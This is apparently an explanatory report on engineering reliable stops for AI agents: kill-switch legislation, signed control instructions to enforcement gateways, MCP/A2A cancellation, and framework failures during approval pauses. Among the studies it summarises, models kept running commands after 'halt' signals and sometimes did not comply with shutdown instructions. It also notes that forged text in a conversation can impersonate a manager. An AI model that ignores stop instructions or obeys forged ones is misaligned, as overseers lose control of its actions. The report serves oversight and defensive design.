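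In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States. Kennedy says developers, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill on 16 September, but Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would extend to search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in tools that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds partly address that worry.

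WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, is closer to what the shop needs. It would ask the US standards institute, NIST, for ways to discover and control agents, including guidance on tracking them, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

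On 26 November the House kill-switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the direction of AI legislation was still unclear and that the states might move faster than Congress.

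## How does a control instruction reach the place that enforces it?

When the support manager suspends refunds, the gateway should refuse every refund call that relies on the authority she delegated, whether the call comes from the refund agent or the retry job. Her click on the dashboard reaches only one service. The gateway needs a message it can check on its own, possibly minutes later and after other programs have stored and forwarded it.

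The control plane writes that message. It confirms that she may suspend this delegation, records the new state and looks up which gateways enforce it. If the shop runs two copies of its gateway to share the load, the control plane signs one message for each copy and gives both messages to the broker. Refunds have stopped only when both copies refuse them.

| Field | In the example | What the gateway checks |
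|---|---|---|
| Instruction identifier | ins-903 | Whether it has already handled this instruction |
| Issuer | The shop's control plane | Whether this issuer may restrict this delegation |
| Target | Gateway copy 2 | Whether it is the target |
| Scope | Delegation D-17, all refund calls | Whether it has a record of D-17 |
| New state | Suspended; refund limit stays at £200 | Whether it can apply every part |
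| Epoch, a number that rises with each change | 42 | Whether 42 is higher than the last number it stored for D-17 |
| Expiry | None | Whether the time has passed, by its own clock |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Whether it matches the issuer's public key |

The fields in a control instruction have precedents. OpenC2, a command language for cyber defence from the standards body OASIS, forms each command from an action and a target, with optional details such as a duration. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes revocations that specify the delegated authority, a sequence number, an effective time and the issuer. Gateways in this design reject any state older than the one they hold.

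The signature is necessary because an encrypted connection shows the gateway that it is talking to the broker, but not who wrote a message that the broker has stored. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, an internet standard by Backman, Jones and colleagues, therefore recommends signing any event that somebody may need to verify after the original connection has closed. The standard covers sending security events, such as the end of a login session, between systems. It requires the receiver to confirm that the stated issuer issued the event, that the receiver is an intended recipient, and that the receiver accepts such events from this issuer and this sender.

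The identifier has to belong to the instruction itself. In *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a single-author working draft, Abak (2026) says that a task or session number is not a substitute. The manager's "suspend" and her later "resume" may concern the same task, so the task number would not distinguish them. Abak also ties the identifier to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the message, which shows whether the content has changed on the way. Each pair of instruction and target counts separately, so a reply from gateway copy 1 is not evidence about copy 2.

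An instruction that loosens a restriction should expire if it is delayed too long, but one that tightens a restriction should not. A "resume" that has spent an hour in a queue should lapse, because the manager's reason for it may no longer hold. A queued suspension should still take effect, since dropping it would leave refunds running. If the manager wants the suspension itself to end at six o'clock, the instruction should include that time as part of the new state it sets.

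### Push, polling and streaming

In push delivery, the sender contacts the gateway as soon as it has a message. This is fast, but the gateway must accept incoming connections, which the shop may not want for a component that guards payments. With polling, the gateway checks for new messages and needs only outgoing connections. If it checks every 30 seconds, a suspension waits 15 seconds on average and 30 at worst. Long polling, which Backman, Jones and colleagues describe in *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, removes most of this wait. The sender holds the request open until it has a message or a time limit passes.

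Streaming through a broker is about as fast as push. The gateway subscribes once, keeps the connection open and receives each message as it comes in. A draft at the IETF (2024), the internet's engineering standards body, describes a version without a broker, in which two parties send each other security events over one connection. With streaming, a broken subscription can look the same as one with no new messages, so the shop can also have the gateway poll once a minute for the current epoch of every delegation it enforces. If an epoch is higher than the one the gateway has stored, the gateway has missed an instruction.

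Under both security-event standards, events are not commands, and receivers may ignore them. This is harmless inside the shop, because the engineers program the gateway to act on events. But if the shop sends the delivery company an event reporting that it has withdrawn a delegation, the company's software can ignore the event and still comply with the standard. The contract therefore has to name the events that the company must act on.

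### What can go wrong at the broker

Brokers commonly offer at-least-once delivery, which means that they resend a message until the receiver acknowledges it. If the broker sent a suspension only once, it could get lost. But if the gateway suspends refunds and its acknowledgement gets lost, the broker sends the same message again. The gateway therefore has to follow the earlier rule that repeating an instruction is harmless, which engineers call idempotence.

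*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, has a rule for progress reports that also suits control instructions. The sender keeps the same identifier on every retry. If a repeated identifier arrives with the same content as before, the receiver returns the record it already has. If the content differs, the receiver rejects the message. In the shop, a mismatch should also alert an engineer, because it points to a software fault or tampering.

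A suspension can also be delayed behind ordinary traffic. If 6,000 order updates are waiting and the gateway handles 100 a second, the suspension waits a minute. The polling standard lets the sender choose which events go first, but priority in the queue doesn't help if the program reading it is busy with a slow job. Control instructions therefore need a separate queue and a separate program to read it.

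If the gateway restarts and resubscribes from the present moment, it misses whatever the broker sent while it was down. The broker may no longer have those messages, because the polling standard allows a sender to discard events that go uncollected for too long or take up too much storage. *Nexus* gives a reconnecting reader a snapshot of the current state, then every event after the last one it read. With a snapshot, the gateway can recover even if the broker has deleted the messages it missed.

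A subtler problem is that an acknowledgement can arrive before the instruction takes effect. Under the push standard, the receiver should check and store an event, acknowledge it immediately and do any further work afterwards. The acknowledgement therefore shows only that the event was stored, and the gateway may still be allowing refunds when the control plane receives it. Liu and colleagues tested a set-up in which a receiver had stored and acknowledged a revocation while the gateways behind it still accepted calls. An acknowledgement from the broker shows even less. Abak says a "queued" response does not normally count as receipt by the enforcement point.

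The gateway should store the instruction before acknowledging it, then send a second report once it has begun refusing refunds. If the broker supports only one acknowledgement, the gateway should send it after applying the instruction. The broker may resend a few messages while it waits, but an idempotent gateway can handle the duplicates safely.

Some messages fail however often the broker sends them, for example because they are malformed. The push standard includes an optional "dead letter queue", which holds these messages until a person examines them. Because a message might sit there unread over a weekend, the system should alert the engineer on call when a control instruction enters the queue, so that the engineer can enter the rule at the gateway by hand.

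### A "resume" that arrives too late

A retry or a priority channel can deliver messages out of order. Zhu and Wang count reordering among the faults a revocation protocol must tolerate. Suppose the gateway has applied the suspension with epoch 42, and the following happens.

1. At 10:20 the manager believes the agent is repaired and sends "resume". The control plane gives it epoch 43, with the state "running, refunds up to £200". The message joins the ordinary queue behind a backlog.
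2. At 10:24 an engineer sees that the agent is still choosing the wrong orders and revokes its permission to pay refunds. This instruction has epoch 44 and the state "running, no refunds". It takes the priority channel, and the gateway applies it within a second.
3. At 10:31 the "resume" reaches the gateway.

The late message is authentic, and the manager was entitled to send it. A gateway that applied instructions in order of arrival would restore the £200 limit and undo the revocation. This gateway compares the message's number, 43, with the 44 it has stored, refuses the message and reports that a newer instruction has replaced it. The engineer's revocation stays in force, and the manager can see on her dashboard why refunds did not restart.

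Timestamps would be a less reliable way to order the messages than epochs. If the clocks on two machines in the control plane differ by a few seconds, a revocation could appear older than the "resume" it was meant to replace. Each delegation's epochs come from a single counter, so the clocks don't have to agree.

Restricting which state changes are allowed provides only part of this protection. In *enclawed* (2026), a hardened gateway for personal AI assistants, an operator can pause and resume a session, but a stop is final, so a late "resume" cannot restart a stopped session. But if someone resumes a session and then pauses it again, a delayed copy of the first "resume" looks like a legitimate request to end the second pause. Detecting that the copy is old requires a sequence number or some other record of order.

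A gateway can safely reject messages with epoch numbers lower than the latest it has received only if each message contains the complete state. Suppose epoch 45 sets a £50 refund limit, epoch 46 suspends refunds, and 46 arrives first. The gateway will discard 45 as old, so it will lose the limit unless 46 includes it too. If messages contain only changes, the gateway must treat the gap between 44 and 46 as a sign of a missing message and refuse refunds until it has fetched the current state.

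The numbers also have to persist across restarts. If a gateway that has reached 44 loses its record of that number, it would accept an instruction numbered 43. If engineers restore the control plane from a backup in which the counter stands at 40, its next suspension would be numbered 41 and every gateway would reject it. Before issuing anything after a restore, the control plane should query the gateways for their highest numbers and continue above them.

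### Stopping the right agent

A gateway can apply a valid and current instruction and still stop the wrong agent. The error often starts in an adapter, a program that translates one system's messages into another's. For example, if a thief steals the manager's password, the shop's login service might send out an event reporting that her session has ended. The event might follow the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security events. The OpenID Foundation has approved the final version, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*. The standard requires each event to name its primary subject, which may be a person, a robot, a device or a group (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

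Here the subject is the manager, and the adapter has to work out how her agents are affected. If she delegated refunds to one agent and weekly reports to another, an adapter using a table that lists only one agent per user may stop the reports but leave the refunds running.

Other identifiers fail in other ways. The refund agent and the retry job share a token, so an instruction that names the account behind it applies to both. A session number may change when the agent reconnects, and the instruction then names a session that no longer exists. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as operating systems, a task identifier may belong to a wrapper, a small program that launched the real process. The system then reports a stop while the process may still be running. The paper calls for identifiers that cover a process and all its descendants, and for a check that the stop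 has worked.

A control instruction is safest when it identifies the delegation itself. In the design by Sharma and Shah, each delegation has a record that names who granted the authority and who received it, and points to the channel for revoking it. When the delegation begins, the control plane can list the related users, sessions and accounts for the adapter to look up. If the adapter finds no match, or several, it should report this to a person instead of guessing. Abak does not allow an ambiguous target to count as a successful delivery. An instruction that resolves to no targets must also remain in the final report, because a mistyped identifier could otherwise be mistaken for a stop that had nothing left to do.

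### Telling the gateway or telling the agent

The signed instruction travels outside the agent, so enforcing it doesn't depend on the model processing or accepting it. The manager could also type "stop paying refunds" into the agent's conversation, or a tool could return those words with its result. Either message works only if the model detects it, treats it as genuine and acts on it. In tests, models have sometimes not complied with shutdown instructions.

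Text in the conversation is also easy to forge. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that a label naming the sender is itself text that other content can imitate, so a customer's complaint could appear to come from the manager. The paper proposes that the runtime set the label in a channel that such content cannot write to. A message to the agent is still useful alongside the instruction to the gateway, to explain why refund calls are failing and request a summary of unfinished work.

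### The Recuse experiments

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often models comply with a request that reaches them as text. A server shows the agent a Recuse Signal, which is a line in a fixed format followed by a notice in plain words. The signal is modelled on robots.txt, the file in which websites ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Through a directive in the line, the server can ask the agent to withdraw ("deny"), slow down ("throttle"), note a caution ("warn") or stop work already under way ("halt"). The line can also include a reason, a scope, an identifier and an expiry. An agent should treat any directive it doesn't recognise as "deny".

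Munirathinam built versions for three kinds of server but measured compliance only over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote machine. The first experiment tested agents when they connected to a server to report how full its disk was. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five runs with a "deny" signal, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. Without the signal, the two OpenAI models always finished the task. When the system prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five, while the other two still withdrew. Going ahead may have been correct if the claim was true, but the server's owner cannot know in advance whether a model will believe the signal or the prompt.

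A larger experiment tried each access directive 20 times on five models. The table combines its results for "deny" with those for a "halt" placed in a command's output.

| Model | Withdrew after "deny" | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

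Llama registered the "deny" notice in only three of its 20 runs, so its result shows little about whether it would comply. The other four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. No model withdrew after seeing "throttle" or "warn", so they distinguished between the directives. But "throttle" had no measurable effect on the number of commands they ran, and no model mentioned the warning to its operator in 100 runs with "warn".

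The "halt" tests used a longer task, a read-only health check that typically took four commands. After the first or second command, the test program delivered the halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The two OpenAI models never stopped in their 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt. The channel affected only whether they mentioned the halt, which they did in all 20 runs when it was in the conversation and in none of the 20 when it was in the output. Munirathinam later repeated the test with the halt in the output. GPT-4o-mini again never stopped, but Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

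Munirathinam concludes that cooperative signals are weaker once an agent is working than when it first seeks access. The OpenAI results support this, but Gemini complied more often with "halt" than with "deny". With only 20 runs of each, that difference could be chance. Still, an operator should not assume that a model that withdraws when denied access will also stop halfway through a task.

In the last experiment, a program around the agent's loop made the decision to stop instead of the model. It scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop when the line appeared. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt and interrupted none of the 60 without one. When the models had to decide, 28 of 120 runs stopped, and 20 of those were Gemini's. Munirathinam notes that the perfect score follows from how the program works. The result therefore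 confirms that the code handles real models' tool calls, but does not measure whether the models would stop on their own.

The shop should not copy this program unchanged, because a scanner that accepts the halt line from any tool result would also stop the refund agent if a customer pasted that line into a complaint. The program must verify that the halt came from the shop, which the signature shows for an instruction to the gateway.

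The paper describes the signal as cooperative and "not a security control", because an agent with valid credentials can ignore it. The tests were small, with short tasks and a single server. They also counted a model as not stopping if it ran two more harmless commands and then reported the halt. Most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so an operator would need to repeat the measurements on newer ones.

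### Revoking a whole delegation

If the manager revokes the refund agent's delegation instead of suspending refunds at the gateway, the instruction has to reach more places, including other companies. Sharma and Shah set out a sequence for this.

1. The source of the authority revokes the parent delegation.
2. The control plane marks the delegations that descend from it as invalid and sends revocation events to the active runtimes.
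3. Each runtime stops new work and cancels or contains actions under way, depending on what kind of side effect they have. It reports any downstream actors it cannot reach.
4. The system revokes external credentials and leases (authority that lapses by itself unless renewed) where the provider supports this.
5. The audit records give the time, how long the revocation took to spread, the actions that finished before it and the residual exposure.
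6. If the revocation takes longer than a limit declared in advance, people take over and handle it as an incident.

Residual exposure is the harm that may still follow. Suppose the delivery company's agent doesn't respond and has four open claims, each worth up to £60. The report should name the company, list the claims and put the exposure at up to £240, so that the manager knows whom to call and how much money is at stake.

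Step 3 depends on the runtime to report which targets are missing. A crashed runtime sends no report, and the control plane could wrongly treat this as meaning that no targets are missing. Abak's draft prevents this by fixing the list of expected targets before checking the replies. The control plane can build such a list from its delegation records and mark every target that has not replied as unconfirmed. It can also start step 4 before finishing step 3, because it can revoke the token without the runtime's help.

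Sharma and Shah list consistent revocation across organisations as an open problem. Their sequence gives no figure for the limit in step 6, so the shop would have to set one from its own drills, including some where the delivery company does not answer.

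## Does cancelling or pausing a run stop the agent's actions?

When the support manager's instruction reaches the refund agent's runtime, some of the agent's tools may already be running. Some run inside the shop's own process, and others run on servers that the shop can contact only through MCP or A2A. Both protocols define a way to ask a server to stop the work.

To cancel an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool call on a local server, the client sends a notification with the request's number. If the server is remote, the client closes the connection on which it was waiting for the answer. According to MCP's cancellation page, a remote server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so a network fault can cancel a call that nobody wanted to stop. In MCP's C# toolkit, a server without sessions ties cancellation to the single web request, but one with sessions ties it to the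 whole session, according to MCP's page for the toolkit. Engineers should therefore test how their own server behaves.

After a cancellation, the server should stop the work and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled, and it doesn't have to tell the client. The shop therefore can't tell whether the server stopped in time or had already paid a refund. Under the protocol, clients should ignore late responses, but the shop should log those for refunds, because they may be its only notice that money has gone out.

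For longer work, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can reply with a task, which the client checks periodically until there is a result. Tasks became a separate extension in the July 2026 revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. A task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation with an empty reply, but the task may stay "working" and may still end as "completed". The "completed" status also covers tool calls that returned an error, so the client needs to check the result.

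The extension lets the client stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. The shop should still keep the identifier, because the July revision removed the request that listed a client's tasks. It should also keep checking the task until it reaches a final state. It should do this before the task's time limit expires, because the server may delete the record after that.

In A2A, the reply to a cancellation request contains the task and its state. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for this call, tells clients to expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancellation. The delivery company's agent could therefore be silent because it has stopped or because it is still acting but no longer sends updates.

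| | MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client cancels | Sends a notification, or closes the connection | Sends a cancel request with the task's identifier | Sends a cancel request with the task's identifier |
| Reply | None | An empty acknowledgement | The task and its state |
| What may follow | Silence, or a late answer | "Working" for a time, then cancelled, completed or failed | No further updates |
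| What the shop should do | Log late answers and check the payment | Keep the identifier and check until a final state | Fetch the task again and ask whether compensation went out |

### Four expectations of a stop

Stopping tools inside the shop's own runtime should be easier because the shop controls the code. In a July 2026 study, Khan tested whether popular agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build runtimes, meet four expectations.

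- B1: While a run waits for approval, none of the effects under control happens.
- B2: A rejected effect never happens.
- B3: After a run resumes, each intended effect happens at most once.
- B4: Once the caller learns that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further effect of that run happens.

No framework promises all this in a formal specification. Khan infers the expectations from the names of the controls, their documentation and practical guides. For example, LangGraph's manual describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses. A maintainer of one framework has also filed the missing barrier for parallel approvals as a defect. Khan calls a violation a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

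Each of these tests ran a minimal workflow of plain functions, without a model. The tool added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log showed whether and when the effect happened. Khan set the criterion for a violation before each test and got the same results in at least three environments.

| Framework and version | Acts beside an approval pause | Repeats an effect on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
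|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set by the surrounding program |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set by the surrounding program |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No; rejects a timeout on tools it cannot cancel |
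| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval step before the action | Not tested | Yes | The effect happens first, and the caller hears of the timeout afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed the pause test. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test.

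### An action beside an approval pause

Suppose the refund agent makes two tool calls in one turn. One pays an £80 refund, which needs the manager's approval, and the other e-mails the customer that the money is on its way. The runtime starts both calls together, so the e-mail goes out while the refund waits for approval. When the manager rejects the refund a minute later, the customer has already read the e-mail.

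LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. All branches that are ready run together, and the next step begins when they have finished. A request for approval suspends its branch, but the scheduler stops the workflow only at the end of the step, after the other branches have acted. Answering the request faster would not help, because the program cannot receive the answer until the step is over.

Khan checked this on 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight parts, one approval and one to three effects. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval happened during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that followed the approval on its own path.

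The last result suggests a fix that needs no new software. If the e-mail depends on the manager's decision, the developer should place it after the approval on the same path. Moving it to a later step on a separate branch is weaker, because the e-mail would wait during the pause but might still go out after she rejects the refund, unless the program makes it depend on her answer. Where the model chooses its own tool calls, as in the OpenAI toolkit, the developer can require approval for the e-mail as well as the refund.

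### Doing the work twice

LangGraph resumes a paused part of a workflow by rerunning that part from the beginning. If the part pays a refund and then asks the manager to approve a goodwill voucher, her approval causes a second refund. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and the JavaScript version does the same. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI save completed work and do not repeat it.

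A developer can avoid repeating the refund by asking for approval before any action takes effect, or by putting the refund in a separate step that finishes before the approval step begins. Using the same payment identifier for each attempt gives further protection, as it does in a handoff.

A crash can cause a similar repetition. Khan reported to LangGraph that, in one storage mode, the framework saves the results of a finished part and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the finished part while another did not. Several developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and three proposed changes would make the framework save the results first.

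### Why work goes on after its caller has stopped waiting

Python programs often use the asyncio library to run many jobs in one thread. Each job pauses at marked points to let the others run, usually while it waits for a reply from the network. Cancelling a job raises an error at one of these points. If the refund tool is written this way and has not yet sent the payment, the error stops it from doing so. Such tools stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks where the study tested them.

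Many tools contain ordinary blocking code, which would hold up every other job in the same thread. The runtime therefore runs each of these tools in a separate worker thread, while a job in the original thread waits for the result. Cancelling the run ends only the waiting job. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside, so the tool keeps running and may still make a payment after the runtime has reported to its caller that the run is cancelled.

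In JavaScript, a promise is an object representing a result that will arrive later, and the language provides no way to interrupt one. A program can pass the tool an AbortSignal, but this only works if the tool's code responds to it. In the LangGraph.js test, the framework reported the run as aborted, but the effect still happened afterwards.

A developer can have the tool check for a cancellation immediately before its commit point. This leaves only a short interval, between the check and the payment, in which a cancellation would arrive too late. Ending the process would stop the thread, but it would also stop everything else running in it.

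Timeouts often work the same way, because the caller stops waiting after a set time. They can do more damage than a cancellation, since programs commonly retry after a timeout. If a call to the refund tool times out after 30 seconds, but the tool pays a second later and the program retries the call, the customer may be refunded twice and receive £160.

The frameworks handle this differently, so the fault is avoidable. Developers cannot set the OpenAI toolkit's built-in timeout on a blocking tool. This is inconvenient, but they discover the problem while writing the program rather than after a double payment. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool has finished, then reports a timeout. The deadline did pass, but the report can mislead the caller into thinking the refund was not made.

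Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found thirteen direct reports of these failures in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. Five of the reports concerned parallel approvals, but none described an action that happened while somebody was still deciding. The search therefore supports the findings on cancellation and repetition better than the finding on pauses. It doesn't show how often any of these failures happens, because nobody knows how many runs went unreported.

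### How often do agents trigger the pause failure?

An agent can only act during a pause if it has two things to do at once. To measure how often models create this situation, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two harmless lookups. Khan then counted how often a model called the consequential tool and a lookup in the same turn, over 100 runs per task. Khan also ran three of the tasks through LangGraph and recorded whether the consequential action took effect during an approval pause.

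| Model | Pattern appeared, ten tasks | Effect during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 runs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

An effect occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). When every effect had to pass Khan's gate, this happened in none of the 1,200. The three tasks were the ones most likely to cause the problem, so the 18% rate applies only to them. With GPT-4o, the problem also occurred in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

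The percentages also depend on how the experimenter connects to the model. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls through a shared routing service, but in a control test they did not combine harmless lookups there either. The figures for these three models come from direct connections to a provider, where the Gemini and DeepSeek versions tested were newer than those tested through the routing service. DeepSeek's two columns also come from different versions. Llama's 8% excludes 117 runs in which the model invented tool names.

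Whenever a model produced the pattern, the effect happened during the pause, largely because of how the experiment was designed. The model's turn contained one consequential call and at least one lookup, and the test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer places the approval directly before the consequential action, the same turn should let only the lookup run early. The 215 runs measure how often models produce a turn that fails under this layout. They do not measure how often agents in use act during a pause, and Khan does not claim that they do.

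The pattern was rare on tasks that somebody else wrote. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. In 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches that contained a consequential call, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and acted afterwards. However, in nine of its 52 batches with a consequential call, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together, a more serious pattern that Claude never showed.

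Whether the task requires two actions seems to matter most. On five tasks chosen because they do, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. A shop that refunds a customer and then writes to them has this kind of task, so it should test the pause on its own workflow even if the benchmark rate looks reassuring. It should test again when it changes models, because several of the models studied are no longer current.

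### Would a workflow engine solve it?

Engineers often use workflow engines to make long-running programs reliable. Khan repeated the tests on one of the best known, Temporal (server version 1.31.2). Temporal records the result of each completed activity, its term for a step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it replays this history and reuses the recorded results.

This kept a payment made before the approval from happening again, even when the test shut down the program and a new one replayed the full history. The test limited every activity to one attempt so that Temporal's own retries would not affect the results.

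The other failures remained. One activity, running in parallel with a wait for approval, took effect before the decision, and another took effect after its caller had received a timeout. Khan doesn't count the first as a broken guarantee, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running activity in its reply to a heartbeat, a short message reporting that the activity is still working. An activity that sent heartbeats learned of the cancellation and produced no effect, while the same activity carried on when it sent none. If the shop moved its refund agent to Temporal, it would avoid paying a refund twice when a run resumes, but its engineers would still have to add heartbeats to long activities and solve the approval problem separately.

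### Serialise, leak or admit

The approval problem appears in such different systems because each faces the same choice. Khan assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time and produce effects independently, and that an approval suspends only its own branch until control returns to a caller who can relay the decision. When an approval and another effect share a step, there are three possibilities.

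- Serialise: the scheduler holds back every effect in the step until all its approvals have an answer.
- Leak: nothing holds the effect back, and it happens during the pause.
- Admit: a separate component checks each effect before it happens, and holds it if a decision is pending.

The other branch can reach its commit point while the approval is still open. If nothing delays it, its effect leaks before the approval is decided. If the step's own scheduler delays it, the effects run one after another. Any other delay comes from the separate check, which is outside the schedule.

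This is more a classification of the designs by the source of the delay than a discovery. It is still useful because it shows that a framework cannot guarantee the pause if it runs consequential branches freely and keeps enforcement inside the same schedule. The separate check can be part of the framework, as the study acknowledges, but a company can install an external one without waiting for six frameworks to change.

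Running refunds and e-mails one at a time may be enough for a small shop. Lookups could still run together, and the delay would be a few seconds at most when no approval was pending. τ-bench's own agent goes further and drops every tool call after the first in each turn.

### SoundGate

Khan built the separate check as a program called SoundGate, which runs outside the framework. Before each tool acts, a short wrapper around it sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that names the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order.

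1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the effect. This is the fence that catches a worker thread still running after cancellation.
2. If the gate has already released this effect for this run, refuse it as a duplicate. This prevents a second refund on resume.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse it.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it, and the tool acts.

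A hold applies to one effect, not the whole run, so the shop's refund agent could go on reading orders while a refund waited. This also means that the developer must mark the e-mail as needing approval too. If only the refund is marked, SoundGate will release the e-mail during the pause under rule 5. If both are marked, the manager has to decide on each, because rejecting the refund does not reject the e-mail.

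SoundGate recognises a repeated effect only if its key is the same each time, so the key has to be made from something stable, such as the order number, rather than an identifier that the framework creates afresh for each attempt. Different effects also need different keys. If a customer returns two items from one order and the key contains only the order number, SoundGate will block the second refund. This error is annoying but visible, and an engineer can correct it by adding the item to the key.

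The gate also keeps separate records for each run. If the hourly retry job starts a new run for an old refund, the gate does not treat the refund as a duplicate or apply the first run's cancellation to it. The job must submit the refund under the original run's identifier, or the shop must rely on the payment company to recognise the duplicate.

If the manager cancels the run just after SoundGate has released a refund, the payment can still go out, because releasing an effect doesn't complete it. Stopping the payment at that point would require a fence at the payment company. If the tool instead crashes between the release and the payment, the refund can go unpaid, because the gate will reject the next attempt as a duplicate. As in the handoff, somebody must check with the payment company before a new attempt.

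Some payments have two commit points, one when the company reserves the money and another when it collects it. Each needs its own key and its own check. If the manager allows the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until another action releases it.

A held effect waits indefinitely unless someone approves or rejects it. Khan therefore added and tested a small program that rejects any effect still waiting after a time limit. The rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later. This is a safe default for refunds, provided someone learns of the rejection and the customer is not left waiting for a refund that isn't coming.

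### Does every action pass the gate?

SoundGate blocked the measured failures in all six frameworks, but only for effects that passed through it. If a developer adds a new tool that pays vouchers and forgets SoundGate's wrapper, the vouchers still go out during a pause or after a cancellation. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, but in a large codebase, finding every tool that needs it takes much longer than writing it.

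SoundGate includes a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls built at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. The operating system can provide a firmer check by blocking all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. When Khan ran the repairs for the five Python frameworks under this restriction, they still worked, and a connection from an unwrapped tool failed. The forgotten voucher tool would then produce an error on its first use, which is much easier to notice than a payment that went through when it should have waited.

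Under this arrangement, a real payment could not go through even after SoundGate released it. SoundGate only returns a verdict, and the wrapped tool then has to make the payment itself. But the tool can reach only the gate, not the payment company. The shop would need a relay at the permitted address that forwards only released payments. This problem did not arise in the tests because they used scripted agents without outside services.

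Network restrictions also don't block effects that don't use the network, such as writing a file that another program reads. If the agent keeps the retry list in a shared file, writing to that list could be one such effect. Blocking these effects requires additional operating-system rules, which Khan demonstrated on small examples.

### Cost and verification

A SoundGate check took about 0.05 milliseconds with records kept only in memory, and about 7 to 11 milliseconds with records on disk, where they survive a crash. Both times are short compared with how long a model takes to respond or a manager takes to decide. With 128 clients at once, the disk version handled about 12,000 checks a second on one workstation, far more than the shop's refunds would need.

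To test whether the gate disrupts normal work, Khan ran twenty τ-bench shop tasks with and without it, approving every action immediately. All twenty consequential actions that reached the gate went ahead, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Success differed on eight tasks, including three that the agent solved only with the gate. Since the gate refused nothing, Khan attributes these differences to the model and the simulated customer. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

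If SoundGate is unavailable, the wrapper blocks the action, so an outage stops all gated refunds. The study tested a version with three copies. When the leading copy failed, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still recognised an effect that the first had released. Checks take longer when the copies are far apart. With a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between machines, each check took about 21 milliseconds.

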